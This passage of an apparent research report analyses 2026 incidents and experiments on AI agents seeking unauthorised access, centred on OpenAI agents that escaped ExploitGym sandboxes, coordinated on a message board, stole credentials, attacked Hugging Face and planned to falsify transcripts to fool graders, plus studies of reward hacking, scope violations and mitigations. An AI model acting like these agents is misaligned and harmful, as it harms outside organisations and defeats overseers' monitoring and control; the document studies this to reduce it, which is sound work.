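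METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents routinely deceived or overreached to complete hard tasks, or to appear to complete them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. In the individual cases too, agents nearly always took access to serve the task at hand, with ROME as the possible exception.

The list can't show how often such incidents happen. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the ones it thought most interesting, which gave 18 incidents. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, so nearly half the list depends on what one company chose to publish. Two came from companies that asked to remain anonymous. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

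Known cases are also biased toward behaviour that is easy to detect. ROME's behaviour came to light because it triggered a firewall, and an agent that quietly read a spare password would probably not have triggered one. Even Anthropic's deliberate search missed one incident at first. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe as the four it already had.

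Even when the total number of runs is known, the rate calculated from it can mislead. Six of 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but most of those runs probably never offered the same opportunity. When Anthropic simulated a broken exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved this way in about 30% of cases, always after stating that the environment was simulated.

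AISI reviewed every run of its July 2026 test, which makes its figures more useful. The 19 out-of-scope actions mentioned earlier came from 10 of its 122 runs: nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no out-of-scope actions in their 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

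A mistake in some of AISI's prompts led agents to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope, so they may have thought they needed the outside access. But agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. The access was optional in those runs, so the belief that the task was impossible can't fully explain why agents went out of scope.

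## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The agents wrote down much of their reasoning as they worked, so it is possible to trace how they went from answering a test question to breaking into another company's servers.

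### What happened

The test was ExploitGym. The paper that introduced it, *ExploitGym* (2026), describes 898 tasks built from real flaws in ordinary programs, a browser component and the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent has to use a specified flaw in a target program to obtain a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

The sandboxes had no internet connection, but they all shared a package server inside OpenAI from which agents could install software. From 7 July OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. It intended each agent to work alone. It had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do without them. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other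 agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet through the package server and set up a message board on it.
- **10 July.** An agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, which were exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the board.
- **11 to 13 July.** Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. They ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, collected more credentials, and copied private test data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.
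- **13 to 19 July.** Agents gained administrator privilege on OpenAI's package server and then on a cluster of its research computers. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the test, and the next day it made the connection with the attack on Hugging Face.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The 1,200 were a small minority of the agents OpenAI started, but OpenAI has withheld the exact total. Many of the other 500 had no chance to join because they had finished before the attack or arrived after it. Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% took part.

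### Who investigated

OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside investigation the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, which they believe cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

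The investigators took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read was from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July and how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI has given the only detailed account of those matters, although it had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its key findings.

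Another limitation is that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, did most of the reading. Many transcripts run to millions of tokens, so the investigators had the model search and classify them. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues caught no outright lies but say they might have missed some. The counts below are therefore approximate, and the account of the agents' motives may be too favorable.

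### From a flag to a break-in

The message board began when an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 posted a request for ideas. After about seven hours, it had concluded that its task was impossible because the target program threw away the only output through which the flaw could have revealed the flag. Other agents found the request and started posting too.

The summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They had figured out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so an agent could calculate its own flag without attacking anything. They then spent days on much harder work because they thought the grader would reject a calculated flag.

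That belief was reasonable, because the instructions said that any method except the intended one would count as failure, and some agents had read the paper and its published code, which require both the right flag and the right flaw. The agents expected a second model to read their transcripts and look for the first mention of the flag. They used the word "poisoned" for an agent that had already seen its flag. Some therefore wanted to fake a proper solution and also to alter the record of what they had done.

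From there, the path to Hugging Face's servers went roughly as follows:

1. To pass an impossible task, an agent had to make a calculated flag look as if it came from the intended flaw.
2. To do that, it had to replace the target program with an easier one, falsify its transcript, or interfere with the grader.
3. To choose among these and make one work, it needed to know how the grader operated.
4. Records of other runs might show this, and Hugging Face held some related records in restricted datasets.
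5. To read restricted datasets, it needed a credential, and control of Hugging Face's servers would open more of them.

PHASEONE10841 made the link to Hugging Face on 9 July, after noticing a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a similar test. It asked whether anyone had a login. A different agent took up the search and found the 14 credentials the next morning. The first credentials were thus a means to open one dataset. The attack became much broader on 11 July, when the same agent found a way to make one of Hugging Face's servers reveal private data. Another agent posted a reproduction of the result on the board, and hundreds of agents then left other projects to join the attack.

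The chain was based on a mistake, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag and would have accepted the calculated one. Some agents had the correct flag for days while they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI says they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score."

The link between the grader and Hugging Face was weak too. Some agents thought Hugging Face might host part of the grader or the target programs, but the investigators could not find out whether the agents had good reason to think so.

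Access to Hugging Face was therefore neither assigned nor required. Even if the agents had been right about the grader, Hugging Face was only one of several leads, some of which stayed inside OpenAI. But optional access can still be attractive to an agent that expects to fail. An agent with an impossible task and a flag it expected the grader to reject had a $V_0$ close to zero. Any small chance of finding something useful was a gain, and the cost $c$ was only computing time that it had no better use for. Hoffmann's attacker with a fixed budget is in the same position.

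### The reasons agents gave

The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July, the hour when the most agents joined. GPT-5.6 Sol tagged each agent with every reason it found in the agent's reasoning, so the numbers add up to more than 100.

| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, its code, or direct access to it | 97 |
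| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The model also assigned each agent one main reason. For about 60% of agents it was to understand the grader or get its code, for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records, and for about 10% it was something else. The first two categories overlap, since an agent might look for other agents' records to learn what they could reveal about the grader.

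A general interest in infrastructure and credentials was therefore common but seldom the main motive. Most agents sought something connected with the test. The investigators did not have time to check the tags closely. Also, all 100 agents joined after others had shown that the attack worked, so the agents that started it may have had a different mix of reasons.

Wijk and colleagues found that many agents could not say how the attack would help them on the test. These agents hoped to find something interesting and share it. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and later helped direct the attack, knew that an earlier search of the records had found nothing for its task. It went ahead partly because it had a large budget left and might help others.

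### Access for the group

OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This is the part of the incident most like instrumental convergence. The agents on the board had many different target programs, and no one knew which login or server would matter, so it made sense to collect access that could serve many purposes. This kind of uncertainty was the first condition under which the theory predicted optional access.

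But the agents had similar goals. Each was trying to pass a question on the same test, and most faced what they thought was the same obstacle. Convergence across hundreds of versions of one goal is much weaker evidence for Bostrom's thesis than convergence among agents doing different tasks, such as writing a report, booking travel and fixing a website.

The agents' treatment of their own survival also fits poorly with Omohundro's expectation that sufficiently advanced systems would protect themselves. On the message board, agents recruited others for experiments that would probably end or ruin the recruits' runs. One coordinator gave permission only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath". The volunteer believed the grader would fail it anyway and decided to go ahead. Another agent, which had a very large budget left, was reluctant but agreed after concluding that its own prospects were close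 to zero.

Not every agent made the sacrifice. Agent 49903 had invented a way to send information about the grader back to the board after an agent submitted its answer. When its own turn came, it estimated that its experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might spoil its own result in more than 20%. It explicitly weighed the gain against the loss, as in the earlier inequality, and removed the experiment minutes before submitting.

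Messages from other agents clearly influenced who attacked and how. One agent paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. A third wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking too. In cases like these, an agent could take the subgoal from the board instead of deriving it from its own task.

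### Agents that declined

Some agents read the board and left. One noted that others were gaining control of Hugging Face's servers, called this "clearly unethical" and wrote that it would not take part. Another identified the Hugging Face account that was uploading malicious datasets and decided to avoid it. According to OpenAI, a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

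More often, an agent with doubts changed some detail and carried on. One had a stolen key that could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's machines. It left the machines running but kept using its stolen credentials. In another case, an agent found email credentials on a machine the group had broken into and asked the board whether it could email a researcher who used Hugging Face for access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first obeyed. The agents apparently had a firm rule against deceiving people but only a weak one against attacking machines.

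Neither report gives the number of agents that declined, but it must have been small, because more than 90% of those active at the time took part. Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. They also searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did.

A misunderstanding of scope can't explain the attack, because OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was real and off limits. In a sample of between 10 and 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and the investigators found no agent that decided the attack was an intended part of it. By contrast, some models in the Claude incidents took real companies for permitted targets or continued to describe them as simulated.

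### Impossible tasks, long runs and missing instructions

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Dividing each share by the number of tasks in its group gives

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47,$$

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one.

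The difficulty of the task was clearly a major factor in the ratio, but running time also contributed. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while one that is stuck keeps running and has more time to come across the board. The ratio therefore combines the effect of having no honest way to solve the task with the effect of having more time to look for another way.

The record of solved tasks may also be an unreliable guide to which tasks are impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators think 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, more than the 198 that no model had solved. One possible explanation is that some models had passed impossible tasks by other means, since OpenAI's grader checked only the flag. If so, agents may sometimes have earned full marks before July for the same sort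 of cheating.

OpenAI varied reasoning effort, the amount of thinking it allowed an agent, to find the limits of the agents' ability. Some budgets were far larger than any in its commercial products. Agents allowed more thinking were also more likely to probe their sandbox and end up on the message board. Because OpenAI set the budgets, this result is less open to the objection that stuck agents simply run longer. It can't show whether longer reasoning makes a model more willing to break rules or only gives it more chances.

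After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its ExploitGym task. The instructions and software around the model had the largest effect on this rate. Agents in the July runs had only short, generic instructions of the kind OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI then tried the system prompt and harness from its commercial products. The prompt tells the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, and the harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. In preliminary tests, using both could cut the rate of attacks by a factor of more than 100.

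If that result holds up, these attacks depended more on how OpenAI set up the runs than on anything fixed in the models. But the test changed the prompt and the harness together, so the drop might come from better instructions or from tools that left less room to misbehave. OpenAI does not name the model it tested, and it had shut down the internal research model soon after the incident. The word "could" also suggests the best result rather than the average. The agents in July did have one clear rule, to use only the named flaw, and they spent days trying to get around it. The commercial prompt may work better because it forbids harm in general, while the July instruction mentioned only what would count as a pass.

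### What happened in training

Agents had started a similar message board before the July one. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get to the internet through the package server, failed, and happened to leave a file on the server. Four days later another agent that lacked a file left a note asking whether anyone could upload it. Other agents found notes like this and wrote their own.

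By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 26 June the agents gained administrator privileges on the server. The next day staff investigated an alert, traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic made the server unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The new board appeared the next day. The internal research model had been in training while the old board existed, so its agents may have been returning to something that had worked before.

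OpenAI also found training tasks that had rewarded agents for going out of bounds. One agent had to rebuild a program without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on a practice social media site, but its tools could not set the time. It searched its surroundings, gained administrator privileges on the machine and changed the time directly, and it was rewarded too.

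OpenAI reviewed old transcripts with an improved monitor and found that this kind of probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. It was particularly common when an agent lacked a tool or internet connection it expected. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as passing data to agents with other tasks, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks agents learned this from legitimate exercises in which they worked together through an official tool.

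The mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic produced very similar behaviour by training a model on tasks it could cheat on. OpenAI's evidence is weaker because it is a trend from a real training run, and OpenAI has not published a comparison run with the flawed tasks removed. A model that is getting better at hacking will probe more successfully even if nobody has rewarded it for trying. Some of the persistence may also be older. Interconnects AI writes that since roughly o3, a 2025 model, OpenAI's models have tended to exhaust nearly every path before giving up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another persistent model that spent an hour finding a way round its sandbox to publish a result, where earlier models had given up.

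### Habit or plan

A learned habit and a plan worked out from the goal would look alike in several respects. In either case, the agents that looked for a way out would be the ones with impossible tasks. A habit would produce this pattern because training had rewarded probing mostly when something was missing. The 93% figure therefore doesn't help distinguish the two explanations.

The agents' first actions look like habit from training. They turned to the package server and to one another very quickly, as the training runs would suggest. PHASEONE10841 wrote as if it had just thought of leaving messages on the server, but a tendency from training could easily show up as a new idea. Habit also explains why some agents attacked Hugging Face without clearly knowing what they would gain.

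The agents' later actions are much harder to explain as habit. No training task is likely to have taught them to read a paper about their test, infer a second check by the grader and divide up the work of defeating it. Agent 49903 dropped its own experiment when the numbers were unfavorable. PHASEONE10841's successor, which had the same task and a bigger budget, asked others to look for a connection between Hugging Face and the test's target programs. They found none, and the successor then appears to have abandoned the attack, although its transcript ends shortly afterwards. An agent pursuing access for its own sake would have had good reason to continue.

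Some of the activity against OpenAI's own systems was also tied to the test. From 9 July, one agent tried to get the package server to supply a version of the target program that the agent controlled. On 19 July, an agent with high privileges replaced parts of the setup around its assigned challenge. Other access has no such explanation, and the investigators could not tell what, if anything, agents did with the administrator credentials they obtained on 13 July.

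Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* suggests that training a model to succeed at tasks gives it goals at several levels at once: success on the current task, the kinds of action that helped before, and abilities that make it more successful in general. This fits the record better than either explanation alone. Training probably explains why the agents were ready to probe, persist and cooperate, while their reasoning about the grader probably explains most of their choices of target. The third level, a lasting interest in becoming more capable, has the least support, because so few agents had a main reason other than the grader or the answers.

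Researchers could separate the first two explanations, planning from the goal and acting from habit, by rerunning the test with one added sentence saying that the grader checks only the flag. Agents planning from the goal should then calculate the flag, submit it and leave Hugging Face alone, while agents acting from habit should keep exploring. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators report such a run. The investigators could not query or rerun the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

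## Which conditions suppressed access-seeking, and what that predicts

The cases differ in several conditions that might explain how much access each system took. In the table, "fixed actions" means the system could choose only from actions its designers had written.

| System | Goal | Access | Fixed actions? | Did access last? | Cost of failure or detection | Could it stop? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
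| Core Security's planner | Control one named machine | Intermediate machines required | Yes | Yes | Running time only | Stopped at the goal | Took four machines on the way to a fifth, no spares |
| POMDP planner (2012) | Control two valuable machines | Gateways required | Yes | Yes | Small penalty per action | At any point | Took gateways, dropped poor prospects |
| CALDERA | Set by rewards, such as taking data out | Credentials rewarded directly in the published example | Yes | Yes | None in the published rewards | No gain from stopping | Scored credential collection above a shorter route |
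| CyberBattleSim agents | Own valuable machines | Machines assigned, credentials required | Yes | Yes | None at first | No gain from stopping | Learned to collect credentials and take machines |
| Cyber Grand Challenge finalists | Score points | Brief access assigned | Mostly | No | None for failed attacks | Yes, idling scored well | Repeated short break-ins |
| Incalmo | Copy data or gain privilege | Intermediate machines required | Five broad actions | Yes | None | Yes | Took machines on likely routes, sometimes stopped early |
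| o1-preview | Get a flag | Host access required, as far as anyone knows | No | Brief use | None known | Could report the fault | Used the host to get the flag |
| ROME | Training tasks | Optional | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Mined cryptocurrency |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Submit a code change | Optional | No | Yes | None obvious | Could ask the user | Used someone else's token |
| Claude models in hacking exercises | Get a flag | No real use for the goal | No | For the run | None in the exercise | Not without failing | Broke into real organisations |
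| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Get a flag | Optional | No | For days | Mostly computing time | Not without failing | About 700 joined an attack |

Almost any two rows of the table differ in several conditions at once. The planners had fixed actions and a clear rule for stopping, while most of the language-model agents had general tools and an obstacle in their way. The Cyber Grand Challenge finalists had fixed methods, access that expired and no reward for keeping it, so the table can't show which of these mattered. The selection is also uneven, because developers published the recent incidents after something had gone wrong. Experiments that change one condition at a time provide better evidence.

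### A route that needs no more access

A planner that minimises cost takes over only the machines it needs. Most of the controlled evidence on whether language models behave the same way comes from coding tasks on which a model can cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification, so any model that passed the tests had cheated, for instance by editing them. On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time when the tests also contradicted each other.

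Cheating on a test is less extreme than taking over a machine, and the agent can usually open the test file without extra access. But the choice is similar, because in both cases the agent can either stop or use forbidden means.

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave coding agents nine problems with faulty checking programs and nine with correct ones. The agents cheated in 23.6% of runs on the problems with faulty checkers and almost never on the others. The gap is large, though the comparison is imperfect because the two sets contained different problems.

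Unlike *ImpossibleBench* and Gomez's study, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) involves credentials. Agents came across an administrator's credential in 106 trials and used it in 24, nearly always after the database had refused a request. Two small models accounted for all 24. In the task that the researchers had chosen in advance to test this behaviour, no agent used the credential in 288 trials, but no agent saw it there either, so the result isn't evidence of restraint. In 127 of those trials, the agent tried to log in under a guessed identity, such as the default administrator.

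Some agents still seek extra access when an open route exists. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested used powerful office tools when weaker ones would do, and some of AISI's agents left their scope in runs they could have solved as intended. A blocked route doesn't always lead to a break-in, either. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents that met a refused path stopped and reported it in 15 of 15 runs.

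The evidence lacks a comparison of the same security task with and without a permitted solution. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) built 30 tasks that an agent could complete only by going out of scope. They regard their violation rates as an upper bound for tasks that also have a permitted solution, and they suggest testing such tasks next.

### Fixed actions and listed actions

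Core Security's planner could not attack a machine that was missing from its input files. For a language model, a list of actions can also act as a suggestion. In *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), agents on shared systems had permission to do more than their assignments covered. No agent exceeded its assignment unless the option to do so was listed among its actions. When it was listed, a competitive goal led agents to take it, and a stated payoff made this more common.

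*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reports a similar effect from changing a single line of configuration. When the configuration listed a shared message board, 11 of 35 agents missing a required key posted requests for it. When it listed an ordinary software mirror instead, none of 70 agents posted.

General tools probably matter as well. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the larger software tasks when they had a full set of tools than when they had only a simple command loop. The pattern was less clear on short programming problems. They suspect that developers train models mostly with tools, which would make the extra cheating partly a learned habit and not only an effect of having more options.

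### Access that leads nowhere

A network's owner can make access useless by closing off whatever lies behind it. Backes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2017), in *Simulated Penetration Testing and Mitigation Analysis*, calculated what such changes do to an attack planner. Each exploit in their test model succeeds with a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Within a budget, the planner looks for the sequence of exploits with the highest value of

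$$p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_n.$$

A second program searches for the cheapest patches and firewall rules that lower this value, focusing on those that remove a precondition of the current best attack.

The researchers generated artificial networks from records of known software flaws. With about five flaws and five possible fixes per machine, the program solved more than half of the networks with up to 800 machines within 30 minutes. They set the budgets as multiples of the smallest amount that would make any difference. At 2.5 times that amount, the best attack's chance of success fell to zero in almost half of the solved networks.

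A success probability of zero means that no sequence of exploits within the attacker's budget reaches the goal, so the planner doesn't attack. But if a route remains, a fix can increase the access a successful attack gains. Suppose the planner can exploit the target directly with probability 0.8, or first exploit a neighbouring machine with probability 0.8 and then the target from there with probability 0.5. It attacks directly, since $0.8>0.8\times0.5=0.4$. If the owner patches the direct flaw, the best remaining attack is half as likely to succeed, but it compromises two machines instead of one when it does. Backes and colleagues measured only the chance of success, so their results don't show how often this happens.

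The planner can also determine when no route is left, because its model contains every possible attack. A language-model agent has to find out by trying, so closing the last route may make it search harder, at least for a while. This is roughly what happened with the impossible tasks in July 2026.

### Penalties and decoys

*Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley, 2021) added false targets to a nine-machine network in Microsoft's simulator. A decoy looks like a real machine but rejects every login. A honeypot lets the attacker in but holds only fake credentials and links to dummy machines. The attacker lost 100 points on the first contact with either, and 10 points on the first use of a fake credential. It earned 1,000 points for taking control of a real machine and another 5,000 for taking over the whole network.

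They tested four attackers, with the false targets near the start of the attack:

| Attacker | Episodes won with decoys | Episodes won with honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with a table of estimates | 65.0% | 27.4% |
| Q-learning with a neural network | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 59.1% | 18.9% |
| Use any unused credential first | 0% | 0% |

Honeypots clearly obstructed the attackers more than decoys did. But there is little sign that the attackers learned caution, because the agent with a neural network did no better than one choosing at random. The false targets mostly wasted the attackers' actions.

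The rewards didn't make caution worthwhile anyway. Suppose an agent can't tell real machines from false ones, and a fraction $f$ of the targets it sees are false. Ignoring the small charges, an attempt on a random target is worth

$$1000(1-f)-100f,$$

which stays positive until $f$ exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. With nine real machines and nine decoys, each attempt was still worth 450 points on average. A penalty that small compared with the prize can't tell us whether a serious one would work.

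The reward settings also make the attackers' search for credentials hard to interpret. Attackers in the simulator find credentials through exploits, and a successful exploit earned 50 points immediately. The table-based agent used a discount rate of 0.015, so 1,000 points for controlling a machine one step later were worth only $0.015\times1000=15$ to it, less than a third of the immediate reward. This agent's incentive to find credentials therefore came mostly from the exploit reward itself.

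*Optional Traps* (2026) describes a test that separates the effect of decoys from that of ordinary protection. A small language model exported its real target in all 20 sessions on an unprotected system. It succeeded in none of 20 after ordinary hardening, and in none when decoy credentials were added. The decoys got the attacking program's access revoked in 19 sessions, but hardening alone had already cut thefts to zero, so the test could not show whether decoys also help prevent theft.

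There is therefore strong evidence that costs suppress access-seeking in planners, whose designers write them into the objective. These decoy experiments add little evidence that costs do the same in trained agents.

### Time and persistence

Zhong and colleagues let models submit up to ten solutions, with feedback on the tests they had failed. Compared with a single submission, this raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. It also raised the pass rate on the original, fair tasks from 80% to 83%, so limiting models to one submission would have reduced both cheating and success on fair tasks.

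Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied persistence in more detail in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took 102 solvable software repairs and added obstacles, such as making the source code read-only. Eight models had 80 steps each. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agents had seen enough to know this after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls, and 34% used up their step budget.

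All the unsafe requests the researchers counted, such as those to guess passwords, read protected credentials or disable tests, came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck. This supports the idea that agents turn to forbidden means when permitted ones fail. It also suggests that a shorter budget would have prevented some of the requests.

Persistence alone doesn't explain the unsafe requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its budget in most of the blocked runs but rarely made an unsafe request. GPT-5.6 Sol never used up its budget, yet it made an unsafe request in 4.1% of runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 18.0%. A long run gives an agent more chances to seek access, but whether it takes them seems to depend on the model.

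### An acceptable way to stop

The best-tested way to suppress access-seeking is to give an agent a recognised option to stop when it can't complete its task. In one version of their experiment, Zhong and colleagues told models to submit a particular phrase if they found an error in the task. Submitting it ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

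The standard instructions already told the models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test. The option gave them a specific way to do this, and using it ended the run, which removed later chances to cheat.

Gomez's results suggest that shorter runs are not the whole explanation. Gomez tested eight models on the nine faulty problems, giving them a tool for reporting faults, a written policy against cheating, both, or neither. Each of these four conditions had 360 runs.

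| Condition | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Both | 5.3% |

The model with the highest reporting rate worked longer in runs where it filed a report than in runs where it did not. The share of problems solved hardly changed, so the agents were not simply giving up.

Chen and colleagues obtained a similar result with a tool that let agents pass the task to a human. The tool reduced the share of blocked runs with an unsafe request from 3.89% to 0.68%, and the share that used up the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. Even without the tool, the agents could finish honestly by submitting work marked as unverified, so the lack of an exit can't explain their earlier behaviour. The tool came with instructions to use it for obstacles the agent couldn't resolve, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of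 the instructions.

The tool led to early handovers in ten runs on faults that would have cleared after a few tries. On these faults, the success rate of GPT-5.6 Terra, a sibling of Sol, fell from 70.1% to 63.7%.

These findings agree with Anthropic's reruns, in which a model abandoned a broken exercise once it could do so without penalty. However, an exit doesn't always prevent cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) covers 17 experiments in which every agent could write "ABORT" and explain the problem. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The exit may look like a worse choice when teammates seem to be succeeding by cheating.

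### Predictions for language-model agents

Each of these conditions should affect an agent by changing a term in the inequality $V_1-V_0>c$. A blocked task lowers $V_0$, the best result the agent can expect without more access. General tools raise $V_1$ by giving the agent more ways to use what it finds. A long budget lowers $c$ because each attempt uses a smaller share of the budget. An acceptable exit raises $V_0$ again.

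| Prediction | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agents seek more access when their task is blocked | Supported | Nearly all uses of the database credential followed a refusal, and Chen and colleagues found unsafe requests only after the block was evident |
| An agent with a workable permitted route takes no extra access | Contradicted | Office agents used needless privilege, and AISI's agents left scope in solvable runs |
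| Longer budgets lead to more access-seeking | Weakly supported | Extra submissions slightly raised cheating, and OpenAI's agents probed more when allowed more thinking |
| General tools lead to more access-seeking | Supported for cheating, untested for credentials | Fuller tools raised cheating on the larger tasks that Zhong and colleagues used |
| A recognised way to stop reduces access-seeking | Supported, but the effect depends on the model | Gomez, Chen and colleagues, and Anthropic's reruns |
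| More capable models leave their scope more often | Contradicted as a general rule | Capability did not determine scope violations in the tests by Caldwell and colleagues |
| A charge for each extra machine or credential reduces optional access | Untested in language models | Follows directly for planners that minimise cost |
| A credential that opens everything attracts agents more than a password for one server | Untested | Follows from Tarsney's result about near-absolute power |

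The second prediction would hold for a perfect planner with a single goal and a small penalty for every action. It fails for language models, which is good evidence that they also take access out of carelessness or habit. The first prediction is still just as useful, because a blocked task can greatly increase access-seeking even though the behaviour never quite disappears.

### Where the comparison with planners breaks down

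A planner represents a password only through the preconditions in its model, but a language model is trained on a great deal of human writing about computers. The database agents tried common administrator names without any practice on that database. An agent may therefore seek a credential because people in its training text do so, without working out what the credential is for, and the resulting action can look exactly like instrumental reasoning.

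Language models can also invent actions, which makes small tests a poor guide to large deployments. If no agent in 70 runs posts on an unlisted message board, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 400 of 10,000 similar agents would post. One agent's discovery can also spread to others, as it did in July.

Agents can also misjudge the goal, whereas in a planner $V_0$ and $V_1$ come from a goal that someone has written down. The July agents, for example, were wrong about what the grader would accept. Predictions therefore have to use the agent's beliefs about its situation, which can be hard to observe.

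A bigger difference is that developers train language models to follow norms. Unlike a planner, a model sometimes declines an attack because it is wrong.

### Norms against incentives

One reason to think norms matter more is that models behave differently under the same incentives. In the study by Caldwell and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71.1% of the tasks when it had no scope limits, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81.1%. Under scope limits, Opus stayed in scope in 70.0% of runs and Sonnet in only 34.4%, although both had the same tasks, tools and prize, and Opus was at least as able to break the rules. Across all eight models, the share of runs that stayed in scope ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%, but the model with the highest share could complete only 12.2% of the tasks even without limits. These differences measure the gap that Thorstad describes between a means being useful and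 an agent pursuing it.

In 46 runs the agent obtained the flag by forbidden means but never submitted it, whereas a system optimising only for the score would have done so. Caldwell and colleagues describe models that recognised they had gone out of scope and then looked for a permitted solution until they ran out of turns.

Changing the instructions can greatly reduce cheating even when the tests stay the same. On the short programming problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% by changing only the wording of the prompt. In Gomez's experiment, the written policy, which set no penalty for cheating, reduced it more than the reporting tool did.

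One reply is that instructions and incentives are hard to separate. The strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* told models to stop and explain faulty tests, which changes what counts as a good result as well as what is allowed. More generally, one can treat a model's reluctance to break a rule as part of the cost $c$. The inequality then accommodates norms, but it can also explain any restraint after the fact. To make it predictive, researchers would have to measure a model's reluctance in one setting and use that measurement to forecast its behavior in another.

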